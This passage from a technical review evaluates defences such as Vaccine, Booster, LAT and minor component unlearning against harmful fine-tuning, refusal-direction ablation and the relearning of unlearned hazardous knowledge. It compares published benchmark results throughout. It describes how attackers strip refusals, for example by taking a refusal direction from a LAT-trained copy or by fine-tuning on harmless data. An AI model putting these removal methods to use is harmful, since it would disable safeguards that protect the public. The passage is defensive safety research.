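where $\delta_l$ is the perturbation at layer $l$ and $\rho$ limits all of them together. LAT searches for its perturbation over several steps, but Vaccine uses a formula. If $g_l$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at layer $l$, then

$$\delta_l = \rho \, \frac{g_l}{\lVert (g_1, \dots, g_L) \rVert}$$

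Vaccine applies the largest perturbations to the layers where a shift does the most damage. It uses one forward and backward pass to find the perturbations and another to update the weights. The method is untargeted because it never uses a harmful answer.

Booster, which Huang and others published in 2025, works on the weights. Let $f$ be the loss on refusals and $h$ the loss on harmful answers, so that an attacker wants $h$ to fall. Booster simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and penalizes the model for how much the step achieves:

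$$\min_\theta \; f(\theta) + \lambda \left( h(\theta) - h\!\left(\theta - \alpha \frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla h(\theta) \rVert}\right) \right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the simulated step and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the step lowers the harmful loss from 5.0 to 4.2, the penalty is $0.8\lambda$. If it lowers the loss only to 4.9, the penalty is $0.1\lambda$.

For a small step, the expression in brackets is approximately $\alpha \lVert \nabla h(\theta) \rVert$, so Booster favours weights where the harmful loss is nearly flat. Like sharpness-aware minimization in unlearning, it controls the slope only near the current weights, so the slope may be steep again after the attacker takes several steps.

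The papers that introduced Vaccine and Booster reported that both methods left models safer after fine-tuning than ordinary refusal training did, with little loss of performance on the fine-tuning task. Independent tests have produced less favourable results.

### Independent tests of Vaccine and Booster

Kuo and colleagues compared several defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a procedure from Vaccine's developers. The attacker makes 20 training passes over 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful and the rest from an ordinary sentiment-classification task. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model answered after this training. SEAM is designed to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability.

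| Defence | Success of harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None | 76.6 |
| ART | 76.8 |
| RepNoise | 75.8 |
| SEAM | 73.4 |
| Booster | 71.8 |
| Vaccine | 56.8 |
| TAR | 50.4 |
| TAR with ART | 43.0 |

Vaccine lowered the success rate by about 20 points, while Booster lowered it by fewer than five. This is some of the best evidence that training against perturbed activations can protect against weight changes, but it comes from a close relative of LAT, tested on only one model with one attack recipe. More than half of the harmful requests still succeeded.

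It is also unclear how Vaccine's protection affects the model's general ability. Kuo and colleagues report that the TAR model scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model, but they give no such figure for Vaccine.

Hossain and colleagues tested T-Vaccine, a later variant of Vaccine that perturbs selected layers. On two versions of Llama-3-8B, it lowered MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09. The instruction-tuned version often copied an example from the prompt or stopped before answering. Harm after malicious attacks still averaged at least 0.70. T-Vaccine ran at its published default settings, and better settings might have done less damage, so these results don't show that Vaccine itself has the same problem.

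At its default settings, Booster made almost no difference under the full set of attacks. Its average harm score stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

Booster did much better against a weaker attack. Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 training steps and data that was 2% harmful, then tuned Booster's settings against the strongest attack of this kind. On Qwen3-8B, the harm score after the weak attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. On the base version of Llama-3-8B, it fell only to 0.41. When they attacked the tuned models at full strength, every score was at least 0.82.

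Booster can make a fairly effective attack on Qwen3-8B nearly harmless and still fail against a stronger attack, as the sceptics predict for bounded defences in general. Testing only the weaker attack would have made Booster look successful on that model. LAT might also help only within a certain range of attack strengths, but neither of the two studies of LAT models reports how its protection changes with the strength of the attack.

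Kuo and colleagues also found that attackers can often bypass defences against harmful fine-tuning with methods that need little compute and no training, because the harmful knowledge remains in the model.

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) instead assumes that attackers will manage to remove refusal. The method trains a model to behave normally as released but to give plausible, wrong answers after directional ablation. It worked on seven of eight models, where 51% to 90% of the answers to new hazardous requests contained a serious error. It is mainly a defence against ablation, and Russinovich doesn't claim that it stops an attacker who fine-tunes on correct harmful answers. Such an attacker already has some of the information that the defence is meant to withhold.

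### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning a model for an ordinary purpose can also weaken its refusals by accident. Hossain and colleagues tested two kinds of harmless fine-tuning. Afterwards, undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harm score of 0.35, compared with 0.85 after malicious attacks. The 0.35 figure probably overstates the usual damage, because the researchers searched for the most harmful configuration, while a developer would pick settings to suit the task.

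CRL lowered this average from 0.35 to 0.26, so it gave some protection against accidents, but it did not change the average under malicious attacks.

There is some reason to hope LAT would help in the same way. In Che and colleagues' unlearning experiments, harmless fine-tuning tended to succeed on the same models as gradient-free prompt attacks, and LAT was designed to help against unfamiliar prompts. Harmless fine-tuning may also shift the activations on harmful requests only a little, and training against bounded perturbations has the best chance of carrying over when the shift is small. This is still a guess, but it would be easy to test by fine-tuning the LAT model and its refusal-trained control on the same harmless data.

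The choice of data would matter in such a test. Che and colleagues' harmless attack on the refusal models used 64 conversations from UltraChat, which Sheshadri and colleagues had also used to preserve normal behaviour during LAT. The LAT model had therefore already learned to keep refusing while training on similar conversations, so medical notes or computer code would be a harder test.

Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals may not need harmful data. Kuo and colleagues cite work by Guo and others in which 1,000 harmless examples were enough to make models unlearn refusal. A fine-tuning service that only screens uploads for harmful text would miss such data, so the provider would have to test the resulting model too.

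A provider can also add safety examples during a customer's fine-tuning. Developers who download the weights and want to keep the refusals can do the same and check the model before using it.

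## What changes inside the model

LAT could make a model resist an attack by changing it in several ways, some of which would protect it for much longer than others. One study has examined how LAT changes refusal inside a model. For unlearning, researchers have measured the internal effects of other methods but not of LAT, so LAT's effects have to be inferred.

### The differences between harmful and harmless requests

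In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the released model, one trained further with adversarial perturbations of the token embeddings, and one trained with untargeted LAT. They applied the LAT perturbations at layer 4, which had worked best for Casper and colleagues.

They ran 100 pairs of requests through each version. Each pair had a harmful instruction and an everyday one, such as a request for tips on staying healthy. Subtracting the activations gives one difference vector per pair:

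$$d_i = x(\text{harmful}_i) - x(\text{harmless}_i)$$

The average of these vectors points along the refusal direction, but averaging hides how much the pairs vary. Singular value decomposition (SVD) recovers that information. If the differences are the rows of a matrix $D$, SVD writes it as

$$D = \sum_k s_k\, u_k v_k^{\mathsf{T}}$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction along which the differences are longest overall, $v_2$ is the direction perpendicular to $v_1$ along which they are longest, and so on. The vector $u_k$ records how strongly each pair varies along $v_k$. Component $k$ accounts for a fraction $s_k^2 / \sum_j s_j^2$ of the total squared length. For example, if the only differences are $(4, 1)$ and $(4, -1)$, then $v_1$ is the horizontal axis and accounts for 32 of the total squared length of 34, or 94%.

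| Version | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 49% | 5% |
| Embedding perturbations | 44% | 5% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% |

Abbas and colleagues concluded that LAT concentrates the refusal signal, so a single vector approximates it better. They had expected LAT to scatter the signal.

The table supports only part of this. The first two components explain more after LAT, 74% compared with 54%, but most of the increase comes from the second. The first component is about ten times as large as the second in the released model, and less than three times as large after LAT. One could equally say that LAT has made a second direction important.

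It is also unclear whether that second direction is related to refusal. The harmful and everyday instructions differ in subject and phrasing as well as in harm, and SVD picks up any consistent difference. The study could have tested this directly by removing the second component, or by adding it to harmless requests to see whether the model refused them, but it did neither.

### Whose refusal direction the attacker uses

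Abbas and colleagues then ablated refusal directions taken from layer 14 and counted how many of 520 harmful requests each version still refused. They tested each version with its own direction and with directions from the other versions. The table shows the percentage refused, so higher is safer.

| Version attacked | Own direction | Released model's direction | LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
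| Released model | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Embedding perturbations | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| LAT | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

From the first column, Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to ablation with its own direction. The evidence for this is weak when LAT is compared with the released model. The 95% intervals overlap (13.7% to 20.1% for LAT and 16.9% to 23.9% for the released model), and the difference of 3.5 points has a standard error of about 2.4. The intervals account only for variation in the choice of test requests, and a second training run might shift the results further.

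The LAT model's direction (last column) was the most damaging for every version, and it roughly halved the released model's remaining refusals. This difference is over four standard errors, too large to be explained by the choice of requests. LAT therefore seems to have produced a cleaner estimate of a direction that all three versions use.

An attacker can take the refusal direction from a model other than the one under attack. For example, anyone with the released weights can apply LAT to a copy, extract the direction and use it on the original. LAT helped a little against the most damaging direction tested. The LAT model still refused 16.9% of requests, compared with 13.7% for the version trained on embedding perturbations and 10.8% for the released model.

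The embedding-trained version appears strong mostly because the attacker's estimate of its refusal direction is poor. It refused 38.1% of requests when the attacker used the direction estimated from that model, but only 13.7% when the attacker used the LAT model's direction. Yu and colleagues also found that embedding perturbations protected better than LAT when the attacker used each model's own direction, and a poor estimate may have contributed to that result too.

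The study covers only one model and one ablation method, and it counts refusals without measuring whether the remaining answers would help an attacker. It also applied untargeted LAT at a single layer. Sheshadri and colleagues' refusal models were trained with targeted perturbations at four layers and in the embeddings, so their internal structure could be quite different.

### More concentrated, but harder to tell apart

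Abbas and colleagues also plotted the activations at layers 1, 2, 8 and 20 along the two directions in which they varied most. Harmful and harmless requests were harder to tell apart after LAT, which seems to conflict with a more concentrated signal. The researchers attribute the blurring to noise that LAT introduces in the hidden layers, but the adversary is absent when the trained model runs, so any blurring must come from the weights that training produced.

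The two findings can both be true, because SVD shares and separability measure different things. Take a single direction along which the harmful and harmless averages differ by $g$, with variance $\sigma^2$ within each group. If the pairs are random and nobody subtracts the average difference before the SVD, the direction's share of the squared differences is

$$\text{share} = \frac{g^2 + 2\sigma^2}{g^2 + 2\sigma^2 + T}$$

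where $T$ is the contribution of all other directions. The separability along it, as Brugere and colleagues define it for INSEP, is $g^2 / 2\sigma^2$. Greater spread within the groups raises the share but lowers the separability.

Suppose $T = 10$, and that before training $g = 3$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, so the share is 50% and the separability is 9. If training changes these to $g = 2$ and $\sigma^2 = 4$, the share rises to about 55% while the separability falls to 0.5. These figures are made up, and nobody has shown that this happened in the LAT model. The conflict may also be smaller than it looks, because the plots don't include layer 14, where the ablation worked best.

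INSEP's appendices report direct measurements of separability only for the undefended model and for INSEP. Brugere and colleagues give no such figures for LAT, although they trained eight models with it.

Their measurements show that separability can be a poor guide to how easily an attacker can remove refusal. On the undefended Llama-3.2-1B, the direction used by a linear classifier separated harmful from harmless requests perfectly, slightly better than the refusal direction. Yet ablating the classifier's direction raised harm only to 0.40, compared with 0.54 for the refusal direction. The blurred plots of the LAT model are therefore weak evidence of how well it resists ablation.

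### One refusal direction or several

Whether LAT can spread refusal over several directions depends partly on how many there were before training. Joad and colleagues computed 11 directions for different kinds of refusal. Some were for requests involving crime or hate speech, and others were for requests that were incomplete, beyond the model's abilities, or addressed to it as if it had a body.

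On Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. If two directions have a similarity of 0.5, removing one leaves the other with about 87% of its length. Based on geometry alone, removing a single direction shouldn't be enough to stop all these refusals.

Removing the direction for harmful requests nevertheless had a broad effect, also eliminating most refusals in the crime and hate-speech categories. Refusals of incomplete or impossible requests mostly survived, at rates of about 0.3 to 0.5. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusals of every kind.

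Adding any of the 11 directions also produced nearly the same trade-off between correct and needless refusals. The directions differed in the style of response they produced, which could be a flat refusal, a request for more information or a polite change of subject. Joad and colleagues therefore describe the directions as a single control knob for whether the model refuses.

Researchers studied refusal using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few features from a large learned dictionary. Many features were common to several kinds of refusal, while others were specific to a topic or style. Directions that share the common features can point different ways and still have much the same effect when added to the model's activations.

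Researchers haven't settled whether refusal relies on one mechanism or several. Brugere and colleagues cite work by Wollschläger and others, who used optimization to find several independent refusal directions and interpreted them as separate mechanisms. Both accounts could be partly right, since averaging over many prompts tends to find what they share, while optimization can find rarer ways to produce the same behaviour.

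The number of refusal directions matters less to an attacker than whether removing a few of them is enough to disable refusal. A separate direction for declining questions about personal experiences, for example, would not protect a model from misuse. Joad and colleagues did not examine LAT models, so it is unknown whether LAT strengthens the shared core or adds new features alongside it.

### How far unlearning moves the weights

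The internal evidence on unlearning starts with image classifiers, where training a proper control takes little compute. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made classifiers forget particular training images. After unlearning, the classifiers got about 50% of those images right. The researchers then fine-tuned the classifiers on the retained images alone, and accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100%.

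A control classifier trained from scratch without the forgotten images also got about 50% of them right, presumably by generalizing from similar ones, and the same fine-tuning left it at 50%. The unlearned classifiers and the control had similar accuracy on these images before fine-tuning, but only the unlearned ones still held information about them. This happened with a wide variety of unlearning methods.

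Siddiqui and colleagues found that two properties of the weights predict resistance to relearning. One is the straight-line distance between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$. The other is linear mode connectivity, which concerns the models on the line between them:

$$\theta(t) = (1 - t)\,\theta_0 + t\,\theta_u, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

Two models are linearly connected if performance stays good at every point on the straight line between their weights. They can be pictured as lying in the same valley of the loss. If unlearning has moved the model only a short way up one side, ordinary training may bring it back, even without the forgotten data. Returning is harder for a model that is far from the original or separated from it by a ridge of high loss. Siddiqui and colleagues used this idea to design methods that resist relearning better.

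This is consistent with the upper limit on guaranteed protection derived earlier. Under that limit, protection can be guaranteed only if the model's weights move far, but moving them far is not enough. For example, adding random noise to every weight would also move them far, without necessarily protecting the model.

It would be easy to measure how far LAT moves a model's weights, because this requires only the weights of Sheshadri and colleagues' models and of the original models. LAT keeps the training loss high for longer, so it might move the weights further than the same method without an adversary. But Siddiqui and colleagues' results come from image classifiers that forgot individual images, so a greater distance alone would be weak evidence that a language model had lost its knowledge of a whole subject.

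### Which weights move

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, argue that resistance depends on which weights unlearning changes. Their reasoning starts from how fine-tuning works. In a linear layer with output $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij} x_j$, the gradient for each weight is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_i}\, x_j$$

Fine-tuning can't change a weight $W_{ij}$ if its input $x_j$ is zero on the attacker's data. So if unlearning edits weights whose inputs are active on the forgotten material but not on ordinary text, an attacker who trains only on ordinary text can't reverse those edits.

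To measure this, they score how important each weight is for the forget set compared with the retain set:

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{f}}{x_j^{r} + \epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{r}}{x_j^{f} + \epsilon}$$

Here $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ are the sizes of input $j$ on the two sets, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If $\Delta W$ is the change that unlearning made, and $(\Delta W)^2$ squares each entry, the forget-retain alignment gap is

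$$\text{FRAG} = \cos\!\big(F, (\Delta W)^2\big) - \cos\!\big(R, (\Delta W)^2\big)$$

For example, a model might have two weights of size 1. The first has an input of size 4 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set, and the second has the reverse. This gives $F = (4, 0.25)$ and $R = (0.25, 4)$. Changing only the first weight gives a gap of about 0.94, while changing both equally gives a gap of zero even though it moves the model further.

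Chen and colleagues tested several methods on facts about invented authors. The results below are for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, attacked by fine-tuning on both forget and retain data. Recall measures how readily the model reproduces the forgotten answers, so lower is better. Both pruning methods set selected weights to zero. Chen and colleagues introduced one of them, forget-retain pruning.

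| Method | Distance | FRAG | Recall after unlearning | Recall after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.57 | 0.003 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| NPO | 0.75 | 0.000 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.004 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Selective pruning | 120.6 | 0.393 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 81.4 | 3.020 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

(A difference between two cosines can't exceed 1 here, so the listed FRAG values are presumably on a different scale, perhaps multiplied by 100.)

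How far a method moves the model does not fully explain how well the model resists the attack. RMU and NPO moved the model about equally far, but the attack restored much more after RMU. Selective pruning moved it furthest but still did slightly worse than forget-retain pruning.

Across 30 models that had kept their general ability, FRAG had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount recovered, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. The correlation for distance was −0.36. Without Chen and colleagues' own pruning method, the correlations were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance, so FRAG's success doesn't depend on the method they designed around it.

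FRAG is less useful for comparing methods that change nearly all the weights they train by small amounts. In the table, RMU has the highest FRAG of the three methods that don't prune, but it recovers the most, which is the opposite of what FRAG should predict. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG separates selective edits from dense ones far better than it ranks dense ones. LAT trains by gradient descent and probably makes dense changes too, so if someone computed FRAG for RMU with and without LAT, a small difference would mean little.

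The gradient argument also weakens when the attacker has forget-set text, because that text activates the inputs that were inactive on ordinary data. Forget-retain pruning, a selective method, lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score on the cyber part of WMDP from 58.3% to 42.9%, and training on retain data didn't raise it again. But the model's MMLU score also fell, from 78.8% to 66.8% before that training.

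### Changes that are easy to reverse

Another possible explanation involves the model's activations. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues recorded the MLP activations of Llama-3.1-8B on forget-set text and computed their principal components. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest.

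They then followed the activations through unlearning and relearning. Let $h_o$ be an activation in the original model, $h_u$ after unlearning and $h_r$ after relearning. For component $v_k$, the recovery ratio is

$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{(h_u - h_r) \cdot v_k}{(h_u - h_o) \cdot v_k}$$

A ratio of 1 means relearning fully reversed the change along that component, and 0 means it reversed none of it. Gradient ascent made most of its changes along the dominant components, and relearning often reversed over 90% of those changes. The minor components changed little during unlearning, but relearning reversed a smaller share of that change. Other unlearning losses showed the same pattern.

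Xiao and colleagues' simplified theory, which treats training as approximately linear, predicts that after $T$ attack steps

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component and $c$ is a constant. If an attack reverses 90% of the change along a dominant component, it should reverse only about 2% along a component with a hundredth of the variance. The theory assumes that the attacker's data have the same dominant components as the forget set.

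Their proposed remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. They tested it alone and together with CIR, an earlier method that removes dominant components from the gradients instead. Following Deeb and Roger, they had each unlearned model relearn 80% of the forget set and tested it on the rest. Each arrow in the table runs from the WMDP cyber score after unlearning to the score after relearning. The original model scored 57.6%. MLP Breaking is an unlearning method that pushes the outputs of the MLP layers away from their original directions.

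| Addition | RMU | MLP Breaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 → 54.6 | 27.3 → 55.8 |
| MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 26.0 → 52.0 |
| CIR | 28.0 → 50.5 | 20.2 → 37.2 |
| CIR and MCU | 31.7 → 43.3 | 25.9 → 31.6 |

MCU made little difference by itself, and adding it to RMU changed the result by less than one point. It helped much more when combined with CIR. The results support the idea that dominant components matter, but steering the loss away from them isn't enough.

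LAT was not among the methods tested, but it might affect the minor components. If a weight matrix receives a perturbed activation $h + \delta$, its gradient is proportional to $h + \delta$ instead of $h$. The bound on $\delta$ is the same in every direction, so the adversary can push along directions in which activations normally vary very little, and the weights would then adapt to those directions too. But the perturbation may be much smaller than the activation, which would limit the effect. Comparing recovery ratios for RMU with and without LAT would be a good way to check.

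### Four possible changes

These measurements suggest four things that LAT could do to a model:

- It could enlarge the margin, leaving the same refusal signal in place but making it harder to overturn.
- It could relocate the signal to another direction or layer.
- It could create redundant signals, so that the model still refuses when an attacker removes one of them.
- It could erase the knowledge behind the unwanted answers.

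The table gives the result that each change would predict if it happened alone.

| Change | Ablation with the original model's direction | Ablation with a new estimate | Brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger margin | Refusal disappears | Refusal disappears | Harmful answers return, perhaps a little later |
| Relocated signal | Refusal survives | Refusal disappears | Harmful answers return |
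| Redundant signals | Refusal survives | Refusal survives until the attacker removes several directions | Harmful answers return |
| Erased knowledge | Any answers are poor | Any answers are poor | Knowledge returns no faster than a new model would learn it |

For unlearning, a larger margin would mean pushing the knowledge further below the point at which the model expresses it. Relocated signals would mean moving whatever blocks the knowledge, and redundant signals would mean adding more such blocks. In all three cases, the model would still relearn the knowledge faster than a new model could learn it.

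There is little sign that LAT relocates the refusal direction. In Abbas and colleagues' test, the released model's direction still removed most of the LAT model's refusals, though fewer than the LAT model's own direction did. The difference might reflect a slight rotation or just a better estimate. The LAT direction also worked very well on the released model, so it can't be new to the LAT model. When they repeated the attack at each layer, layer 14 was the most effective in all three versions.

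The evidence for redundancy is mixed. The second component is larger, as expected if LAT had added another refusal signal, but removing one direction was still enough to stop most refusals. If LAT creates redundant signals, the attack in Brugere and colleagues' benchmark that removes several directions should work better than plain ablation. Excluding Llama-3.2-1B, where the LAT model refused nearly everything, LAT lowered average harm under that attack from 0.41 to 0.16 but did not lower it under plain ablation. This is the opposite of what would be expected from redundancy, but it isn't decisive, because removing many directions can also damage a model's answers and so lower the harm score.

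LAT protected two of Muhamed and colleagues' models almost completely against removal of a single direction. This could be because those models encode refusal redundantly in several directions, or because over-refusal led to a poor estimate of the direction to remove. Removing further directions from those models, one after another, would help distinguish these explanations.

Erasure is the least likely of the four. When O'Brien and colleagues combined LAT with circuit breaking, the model relearned biology much faster than models that had never been trained on it. A side test by Brugere and colleagues gives similar evidence for refusal. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, their LAT version of Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.79, slightly above the undefended model's 0.73 after the same training. If LAT had removed the ability to write harmful answers, the score should have been lower.

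A larger margin fits most of the refusal results. It explains why LAT helps against disturbances that only weaken the refusal signal but often fails against attacks that delete it, as in the two-feature example. On the same seven models, LAT lowered average harm from 0.32 to below 0.01 under prefilling and from 0.41 to 0.05 under affine editing. Against the automated search, it lowered harm only from 0.82 to 0.58.

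Nobody appears to have measured the margin directly. One way would be to take a LAT model and a control with the same refusal training, and find the shortest vector that makes each model comply when added to its activations. The vector's length should be divided by the activation's length, because LAT could otherwise seem to enlarge the margin just by enlarging the activations. If the LAT model's vector is longer by this measure and points in about the same direction as the control's, a larger margin is the best explanation. If it points in a very different direction, LAT has changed more than the strength of refusal.
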